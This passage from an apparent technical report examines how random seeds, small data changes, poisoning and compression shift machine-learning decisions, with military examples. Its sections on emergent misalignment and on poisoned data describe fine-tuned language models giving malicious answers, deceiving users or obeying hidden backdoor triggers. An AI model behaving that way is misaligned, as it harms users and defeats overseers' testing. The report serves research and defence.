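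The fall in the average is the familiar failure of a fixed model in a new environment. The wider spread is a separate problem, because the seed affects how badly a model fails there. Churn also rose. Two copies disagreed on an average of 50.9 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, compared with 24.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

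In a medical experiment that resembles a change of sensor, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between the models on these photographs than on the ordinary test, and by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 photographs from the new camera. Two of the models were almost identically calibrated on the four familiar camera types (their probabilities matched the true rate of disease equally well), but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A similar experiment with models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence, with only one skin type showing more variation than sampling noise would readily explain.

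The most extreme divergence is between language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer varied. On the ordinary test, all the models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1 percent of answers on average.

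McCoy and colleagues then gave the models pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different arrangement. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Scores on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Checking for shared words evidently works well enough on ordinary examples that a model could fit the training data either with this shortcut or by attending to grammar. The models were reasonably consistent on the stress test's other five main categories of sentence pairs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up which found that the models that handled swapped pairs relatively well and the models that failed lay in separate low-error regions.

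The same ambiguity could arise in a vehicle detector. If military trucks almost always appear in convoys in the training pictures, one training run might produce a model that recognizes the shape of the truck, and another a model that recognizes the convoy. Only the model that recognizes the shape would be safe to use near a convoy of aid trucks.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

All the models above learned from fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns to act, for example to move a robot, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Chance affects this kind of learning in an additional way, because an early difference in behaviour changes the experience the program later learns from.

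Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), so a researcher who had called the higher-scoring group a new method could have published the difference as an improvement. This was one split on one task, but other results were also very uncertain. For one method on a simulated hopping robot, the average reward was 1,632, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 607 to 2,370.

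*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did all the reinforcement-learning papers they had reviewed. Later work focused on better reporting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends confidence intervals instead of single figures. It found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 runs, and much less in the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and tells researchers to run several seeds and keep enough information to repeat each run.

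*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the variation between runs disappeared completely once every source of randomness was controlled. In these experiments, unlike Summers and Dinneen's, randomness from the graphics processor seemed to matter less than the starting weights. An engineer who fixes the seed gets the same model every time, but that model may not be typical, because another seed might have given a better or worse one.

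### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan argues that when two runs of a standard training procedure get different test scores, the models are usually equally good. He trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points apart. If he is right, trying many seeds and keeping the model with the highest score usually won't produce a better model.

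To check, he split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If some networks really were better, the ones that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

Jordan explains this with what he calls independent errors, meaning that whether a network gets one picture wrong has almost no bearing on whether it gets another wrong. In one pair of pictures, 36.2 percent of the networks got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If the errors were independent, about 22.0 percent (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8 percent did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

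Independent errors alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy over all the pictures that might have been in the test set. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 on ImageNet.

He also derived a formula for the remaining noise. For a task with two possible answers, an error rate e and n test cases, the variance of the test score between runs is approximately

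e / 2n

With an error rate of 5 percent and 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation is √(0.05/20,000), or about 0.16 percentage points. With a million pictures, it falls to 0.016.

If Jordan is right, picking the best-scoring of many seeds is pointless, and a single run is enough to judge a standard training procedure. An army that only wants to know how many errors a model will make on familiar kinds of pictures would not need to worry about the seed. The evidence is strong because it comes from hundreds of thousands of trained networks.

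### Why averages are stable and single decisions are not

Jordan's findings are compatible with high churn. Suppose that every network gets the same 9,000 of 10,000 pictures right, and that the other 1,000 are coin flips. A network gets 9,500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), about 16 pictures or 0.16 points, because the lucky and unlucky flips mostly cancel out. But two networks disagree on about half of the 1,000 hard pictures, so churn is 5 percent. These invented numbers are close to the ones Jordan measured. With a hundred times as many pictures in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the score would shrink to 0.016 points and churn would still be 5 percent.

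There is a reason to expect churn to be about as large as the error rate. Take all the pictures that a share q of runs would label "tank", and suppose that a share q of those pictures really do show tanks. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that image networks come close to this, and Jordan builds on their work. A run is wrong about such a picture if it answers "tank" when there is none, or "no tank" when there is one:

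q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Two runs disagree if one answers "tank" and the other does not, which also has probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all pictures, churn therefore equals the error rate. Since the two runs make the same number of errors, half of the disagreements are negative flips, so about half of the second model's errors are ones the first model did not make. A new seed alone would produce about 500 new errors in a model with an error rate of 10 percent, so the 500 in the earlier example are not unusual.

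Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found a similar gap on nine chemistry data sets. Two versions of a model differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test cases. The researchers redrew the training examples for each version, so chance settings account for only part of this disagreement.

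Churn is concentrated in certain cases. Of the 9,815 ordinary test examples that McCoy and colleagues used, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong, so they agreed on 72 percent. Engineers can look for the disputed cases in advance by training extra copies of the model. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that the cases on which equally good models disagree often include most of the cases whose answers change after an update.

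Jordan found that the reassuring result fails when the test pictures differ in kind from the training pictures. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several collections. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary pictures, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches. At that rate, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on sketches, on average. He does not know why this happens, but he showed mathematically that true accuracy can vary between runs only if errors are correlated, so that a network that misclassifies one sketch is more likely to misclassify others. Chance differences on individual pictures then no longer cancel out. McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences are an extreme example, since a model that relies on shared words gets nearly all of them wrong.

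Shorter training also made true accuracy vary more between models. After 4 passes through the data, its standard deviation was 0.52 points, about sixteen times as large as after 64 passes. An army that retrains in a hurry may therefore get a noticeably better or worse model by luck, even on familiar pictures.

### Do larger pretrained models vary less?

Larger pretrained models often differ less from one another on ordinary inputs, mainly because they make fewer errors and start from shared weights. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same weights. The table compares the error rates and churn of several models. Its last column is churn divided by the error rate, which would be 1 if Jiang and colleagues' condition held exactly.

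| Model and test | Start of training | Error rate | Churn | Churn ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | Random weights | 10.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | Random weights | 28.1% | 20.7% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | Random weights | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| BiT, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretrained | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
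| BERT, sentence pairs (McCoy and colleagues) | Pretrained | about 16% | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | Random weights | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ObjectNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretrained | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

The pretrained models have less churn even relative to their errors. Their churn is about half their error rate, compared with two thirds or more for the other models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The advantage may disappear if the supplier replaces the pretrained model, since the old and new versions would no longer share a starting point.

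On a stress test using pictures with very low contrast, BiT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, against 0.1 on the ordinary test. On ObjectNet, another stress test, its accuracy varied more than that of the smaller ResNet-50 (0.5 points against 0.2), although BiT was right twice as often.

A larger model can also be less stable in fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so the choice of seed did matter for the larger one. Kwok and colleagues found that the stability gained from pretraining depended on the task. An image model was more stable when pretrained on a task with 100 classes and fine-tuned on one with ten than the other way round. As with BERT, longer pretraining sometimes made OLMo, a language model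 with billions of parameters, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle.

Work from 2025 and 2026 on language models has mostly measured loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.0082 between runs of a model with 300 million parameters. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072. As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, one source of chance was enough to produce almost all the variation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a model with 50 million parameters. The two models trained on very different amounts of text, so these figures do not show that smaller models vary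 less. Because loss is an average, it can hide changes in individual answers, just as accuracy does.

Jordan found that most of the variation in test scores was noise from a limited test set, but in some language-model experiments, including those with the 50-million-parameter model, differences between runs cause more of the variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that repeated fine-tuning with new seeds gave a spread about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

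The seed can affect safety results too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmful answers, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied.

The most direct evidence on the effect of model size comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They trained language models of several sizes from different seeds and measured how far apart their predictions were as training went on. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. Even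 so, the models agreed less reliably about rare words than about common ones. If image models behave the same way, greater size will help least with objects that seldom appear in the training data, such as an unfamiliar type of ambulance.

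## How much do decisions change when the training data change slightly?

An update nearly always involves new training data, so any effect of the data adds to the effect of chance. The smallest change to a data set is adding or removing one example.

### Removing one example

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, trained a network on about 13,000 pictures to judge whether two photographs show the same person. They then retrained it with one person's picture left out, keeping the starting weights the same and switching off the randomness in the graphics processor, and repeated this for 25 people. Twelve percent of the answers changed between versions that differed by one picture, although accuracy moved by less than two percentage points. In one case, leaving out an unrelated third person lowered the network's confidence that two faces matched from 0.84 to 0.07.

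Some of that 12 percent may come from the pairing of faces during training, which was still random. A test on US census records did not have this flaw. A network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and leaving one 39-year-old man out of the training data changed 603 predictions, about 2 percent of the total.

Black and Fredrikson also wanted to know how many people were exposed to such changes at all. For a case x, they took the largest change in the probability of any answer k that removing any one training example i can cause:

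LUF(x) = max over i and k of |Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_S∖i(x) = k]|

Here h_S is the model trained on the whole data set S, and h_S∖i is the model trained without example i. The experiments left out 100 examples, one at a time (50 for the faces). The share of cases whose answer changed at least once was about 7 percent for a set of credit records, 10 percent for the census records and 77 percent for the face pairs. A bigger data set did not reliably help, since the share for 60,000 pictures of clothing was within a percentage point of the share for 800 credit records. The network had given many of the unstable answers with more than 90 percent confidence. Linear models were much steadier on every data set except the faces, and the few answers that changed were mostly ones given with low confidence.

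Adversarial training roughly doubled the number of unstable cases on most of the data sets. This method trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that such inputs no longer cause it to make errors. Protecting a model against altered inputs can therefore make it more sensitive to changes in training.

The missing example itself probably caused few of these changes. Summers and Dinneen got as much churn from changing one bit of one starting weight as from varying all the sources of randomness in training, and leaving out an example disturbs training at least as much as changing that bit. When Black and Fredrikson changed the random seed instead of the data, more answers changed on two of their data sets and fewer on two others.

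To isolate what an example contributes, researchers train many models with it and many without it, and compare the averages. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training picture i on test picture j as

infl(i, j) = Pr[j classified correctly, with i in training] − Pr[j classified correctly, with i left out]

Researchers trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training pictures, so that every picture was used to train many networks and left out for many others. They then looked for training pictures that the networks had to memorise and that raised the chance of a correct answer on some test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found such training pictures for only 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92 percent of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training picture had that much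 influence.

Feldman and Zhang explain this by the long tail of rare types in picture collections. A network trained on thousands of ordinary views of a truck loses nothing when one is removed, but if it has only one picture of a truck from an odd angle, removing that picture leaves it with no information about such views. For a weapon model, the rare type might be a civilian vehicle that appears once in the training data.

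In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used much smaller data sets, in which each example should count for more. They measured how much a network's error on one picture changed when they removed another from training. With 500 training photographs and varying starting weights, the average p-value was 0.69, so they usually could not tell the effect from noise. With 150 handwritten digits and fixed starting weights, it was 0.025, and the effect was usually detectable. Pairs of pictures with a clear and consistent effect were rare, but they appeared in several experiments.

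Removing a training example can also change how much retrained models differ from one another. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small problem in which removing one data point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between training runs. Retraining once and testing the result would not reveal this change.

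An engineer may trace a wrong answer to a bad training picture, delete the picture, retrain the model and find the answer corrected. This is weak evidence that the picture caused the error, because retraining alone might have corrected it. *f-INE* (2025) similarly argues that if computed influence scores vary from run to run, removing high-scoring examples may not change the model predictably.

### Adding data from a second source

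Engineers add training data more often than they remove them, and the added data usually come from a different source. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding such data in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four public collections and treating each collection as a hospital. They trained one network to detect a disease using one hospital's X-rays, trained another after adding a second hospital's X-rays, and tested both networks on X-rays from both hospitals. They judged each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy among four groups: X-rays with and without the disease from each hospital.

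In 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), adding X-rays from a second hospital to the training data lowered the worst-group accuracy. The test conditions favoured adding data, since the added X-rays came from the same hospital as half of the test groups. Compton and colleagues note that earlier work had found better average accuracy after combining data from different hospitals, which is compatible with lower accuracy for one group.

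They attribute the harm to a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A hypothetical military case shows how a model comes to rely on one. An army has 10,000 drone pictures, half of which show a tank. An ally supplies another 10,000, taken on routine patrols with a different camera, and only 5 percent of those show a tank. The ally's camera leaves a faint pattern of noise on every picture.

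Early in training, the model can easily reduce its error by answering "no tank" whenever the noise pattern is present, which is right for 95 percent of the ally's pictures. The pattern is also easy to learn because it always looks the same, while tanks differ in angle, distance and cover. Later steps teach the model what tanks look like, but nothing in training makes it stop using the pattern, because the pattern still helps reduce the error.

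The finished model combines the two cues. If it does so in the way that makes the fewest errors on the training data, it multiplies the odds of a tank for that camera by the strength of the visible evidence. For the army's camera the starting odds are 1 to 1, and for the ally's they are 1 to 19. Now take an object half hidden by trees, whose visible parts are three times as common among tanks as among other objects:

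| Camera | Starting odds | Odds after the visible evidence | Probability of a tank | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Tank |
| Ally | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 14% | No tank |

The object is the same in both rows, so the difference in the model's answers comes from the camera. This shortcut changes the answer only when the evidence is unclear. With a tank in plain view, the evidence might be 100 to 1, and the model would report a tank from either camera. Even from the ally's camera, the odds would be 100 to 19, or 84 percent.

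An ordinary test would not expose the problem, because relying on the pattern makes the model more accurate on test pictures from the same mixture. But when the ally's drone flies over an armoured column, where half of the objects are tanks, the model misses the half-hidden ones. The model can also mistake other objects for tanks. If 95 percent of the ally's pictures had shown tanks, the model would classify a tractor as a tank with 86 percent confidence (odds of 19 to 3), even if the tractor's visible parts were three times as common among other objects as among tanks.

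Compton and colleagues found evidence for most of these steps in the X-rays. The share of patients with a disease differed between hospitals. For example, 6.8 percent of patients had pneumonia at one hospital and 1.3 percent at another. The images also contained traces of the hospital they came from. A network given an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6 percent accuracy, and could name the exact collection 73 percent of the time. Networks trained only to find disease also picked up these traces. A simple linear classifier could identify the hospital from their internal values almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in their training data.

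The pattern of errors also suggested a shortcut. A model that relies on the hospital should do better on patients for whom guessing from the hospital gives the right answer, and worse on the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases in which adding the second hospital's data did harm. The added data often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is hard to see on an X-ray, but almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see. One possible reason, as with the half-hidden tank, is that a model relies on the source of an image when the object is unclear.

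A common remedy is to discard pictures until the disease is equally frequent in both sources, so that the source no longer predicts the answer. Compared with using all the pictures, this improved the result in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Discarding pictures also leaves less data for training, and it made the model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped.

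Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays changes the number of training images a lot, but the change looks slight to a person because the new X-rays look like the usual kind. These experiments cannot show whether military sensors leave traces in their images as strong as those left by hospital equipment.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Training a language model on a small set of examples about one subject can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

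The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that the original researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. A second set of controls, trained on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, did not become misaligned on the ordinary questions either. The second result suggests that insecure code alone does not produce the effect, and that it matters whether the assistant in the examples is deceiving the user.

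In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other topics. Each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. Inside the model they found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the model learned to play malicious characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on narrow examples makes it more likely to play one. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad effects contested.

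When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a training set of 6,000, misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Later work found that the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They used two random seeds per model. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The two consistent cases were the largest models from their families, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) partly fits this pattern, reporting that insecure code made all four large models it tested less aligned.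 Smaller models can also become misaligned when the training data are different. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model of 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. The models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data, gave such answers to 27 to 35 percent of unrelated prompts.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, engineers could have stopped training early enough to avoid it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early worked less well when the models were tested with prompts designed to provoke bad answers. On those prompts, one of the models that had been stopped early behaved much like its fully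 trained version.

Repairs to a misaligned model can look more effective than they are for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the measured misalignment by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations answered ordinary questions normally, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code, which resembled the bad training data.

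Mixing the harmless examples in from the start had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when they asked for the answers as Python code. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. These models gave some malicious answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip but none to one about being bored on a road trip. Like the network that relied on a hospital's traces, these models had learned to behave differently depending on an incidental cue.

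This is relevant to language models that advise military staff, such as the one that reportedly ran inside Maven, but it doesn't apply directly to a model that only labels vehicles, which has no persona to change. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users, but they did not test this. An ordinary update is also unlikely to contain thousands of uniformly bad examples unless somebody put them there.

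### Deliberately contaminated data

An enemy might try to make a model behave wrongly by poisoning its training data. The poisoned examples often have this effect only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. This response is called a backdoor, and a test without the trigger will not reveal it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays almost the same as the training data grow. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The attack needed about 250 poisoned documents throughout, although the largest data set was 43 times the size of the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Researchers used to describe an attack by the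 share of the data that the attacker had to control, which suggests that a big data set offers protection. Given these results, an army cannot infer from a tiny percentage of bad data that the data are safe.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a small mark and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. They then tested it on those other digits with the mark added, a combination absent from training, and it classified 9.8 percent of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. Without the mark, the network classified at most 0.3 percent as 7s.

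The explanation resembles the problem of the two sensors that always agree. In the poisoned examples, the mark and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so training can tie the false label to either. The clean examples show the same digits without the mark and with their proper labels. That rules out the digits as the cue and leaves the mark, which the network then obeys on other digits too. (Marked digits from 0 to 4 were nearly always misread, with or without the clean data. The clean data made the error spread.)

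Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models, including in one experiment with no malicious content. They fine-tuned a model on 600 obsolete bird names, given in reply to a user called Michael. The model then answered Michael's other questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1 percent of the time. When they added 20,000 current bird names, given to other users, the figure rose to 71.9 percent. The models were small and the researchers had constructed the data to produce the effect, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident. But because the effect of a training example depends on the other examples, an inspector who trains a model on one suspicious batch and finds the model harmless has not shown that the batch is harmless when combined with the rest of the training data.

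### Varied data, and the differences that matter

More varied training data can improve a model, so it would be wrong to infer that armies should keep their training data uniform. In the X-ray experiments, adding data from a second hospital raised the worst-group accuracy in 61 of the 108 comparisons. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, also stayed unusually accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) ruled out the amount of data, the use of captions and the training objective as explanations for most of this advantage. Replacing the ImageNet training pictures with a different collection, however, substantially changed the models' robustness.

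That result shows that the choice of pictures matters, but not that variety does. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites an argument that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the diversity of its pictures, but describes the source as an open question. The idea is plausible, because variety makes shortcuts less useful. If tanks appear about equally often in pictures from each of 20 cameras and in every season, neither the camera nor the snow helps a model predict where the tanks are, so it has to rely on the tanks themselves.

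The hypothetical drone pictures can make this more exact. Let p_army and p_ally be the shares of each camera's pictures that show a tank. If the noise pattern reveals nothing except which camera took the picture, then the best weight for a model to give the pattern, on a scale of log odds, is

w = ln[p_ally / (1 − p_ally)] − ln[p_army / (1 − p_army)]

With shares of 5 and 50 percent, w is −2.9, which outweighs any evidence weaker than 19 to 1. With equal shares, w is zero and the pattern is useless. The number of pictures is not in the formula, although a model is less likely to pick up a cue that occurs in only a few of them. Compton and colleagues found a similar relation in the X-rays. For most diseases, the added data hurt more the rarer the disease was at the added hospital compared with the original one.

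The size of a change in the data therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect. Ten thousand new pictures with the same cameras, backgrounds and share of tanks as the old ones will probably cause about as much churn as a new random seed. A much smaller batch can shift a whole class of decisions in one direction if it creates a shortcut, as when all the new pictures of tanks come from one camera. A batch that breaks a shortcut can shift decisions just as far, usually for the better, though the clean digits show that removing one misleading cue may strengthen another. Rare objects are an exception, because the model may have only one picture of them to learn from.

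Engineers can look for some shortcuts before they retrain. They can train a small network to tell the new pictures from the old ones, as Compton and colleagues did successfully with 64 pixels. If the network can do this, and the objects of interest are more common in one set than in the other, a shortcut is available. The check works only for sources that somebody has recorded. If the new pictures differ among themselves in a way that nobody has labelled, such as the time of day or the crew that flew the drone, the engineers will not know which groups to compare.

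## What happens when the parameters of a finished model are altered?

A finished model's parameters can change without retraining. Engineers may compress the model to fit on a small computer or convert it for a chip that does arithmetic differently. A memory fault can also corrupt a stored parameter. If engineers tested the model before these changes, they tested a different model from the one in the weapon.

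Drones and munitions are especially exposed to this, because their computers must be small and light and use little power, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a larger computer elsewhere. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested language models on choices such as whether a drone should continue its mission or return to base. Their robotics board had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so it would fit on the board only at about 4 bits per parameter (3.5 gigabytes). Image models are much smaller, but engineers compress them too. *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025) describes shrinking a detector for aerial pictures from 22.5 to 6.4 megabytes to run on a Raspberry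 Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card.

### Rounding and removing parameters

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. In the simple scheme that Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026) use in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, a weight w becomes a whole number I times a shared step size S:

w ≈ S × I

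Storing a model's weights with fewer bits can change its output. For example, a model might report a tank when 0.70x₁ + 0.26x₂ − 0.14x₃ is above 0.5. If each weight is stored as a 4-bit integer from −7 to 7 multiplied by a fixed step, a step of 0.1 is just enough to cover the largest weight, and the weights become 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1. An object with the readings (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.53 instead of 0.474, so the rounded model reports a tank where the original does not. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127 and the step shrinks to about 0.0055. The object then scores 0.475, and the model gives the same answer as the original.

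The largest weight sets the step, so one unusually large weight can make the others less accurate. If the first weight were 7 instead of 0.7, the 4-bit step would be 1, and the other two weights would round to zero. Practical schemes limit this problem by giving each small block of weights its own step.

Pruning sets some parameters to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Pruning the third weight in the example would raise the object's score from 0.474 to 0.558, which also changes the answer.

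### Where compression does its damage

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks for each kind and level of compression and compared them with uncompressed ones. They counted the object classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
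|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 |
| Removing 50% of weights | 75.87% | 170 |
| Removing 90% of weights | 72.60% | 637 |

At their significance threshold of 5 percent, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, so the 16-bit result is close to no effect at all. The 8-bit result is probably real, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. The classes that got worse lost far more, on average, than the others gained. (The rounding took place after training. The pruning took place gradually during training, so the pruned networks are not strictly finished models that somebody altered.)

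Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks. Even an uncompressed network got only about 40 percent of these images right, compared with 77 percent of all test images. People who examined a sample judged that 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of other images. A fifth had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the apparent damage involves images with no clear right answer.

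Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning mainly harms accuracy on rare and atypical cases, and suggest that large networks use much of their capacity for these. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that a network may depend on a single training picture to recognize an unusual view. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to poor images. Removing 90 percent of the weights reduced accuracy by 40 percent on pictures with one kind of grainy noise, but by only 8 percent on pictures with altered brightness.

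A recent test comes closer to military use. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, trained a model to find ships in satellite pictures and converted it to 8-bit integers for an onboard chip. The conversion raised the number of missed ships from 267 to 394, out of about 1,600, and reduced false alarms from 236 to 198. The converted model gave a lower confidence score to three quarters of the ships that both versions found. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a ship from 0.30 to 0.10 reduced the share of missed ships from 24 percent to 17 percent, close to the original 16 percent, but increased false alarms. Much of the loss therefore came from keeping a threshold that suited the unconverted model. The score for identifying ship types fell by about a seventh, both for the ten most frequent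 types and for all types together, so rare types were not clearly affected more than common ones.

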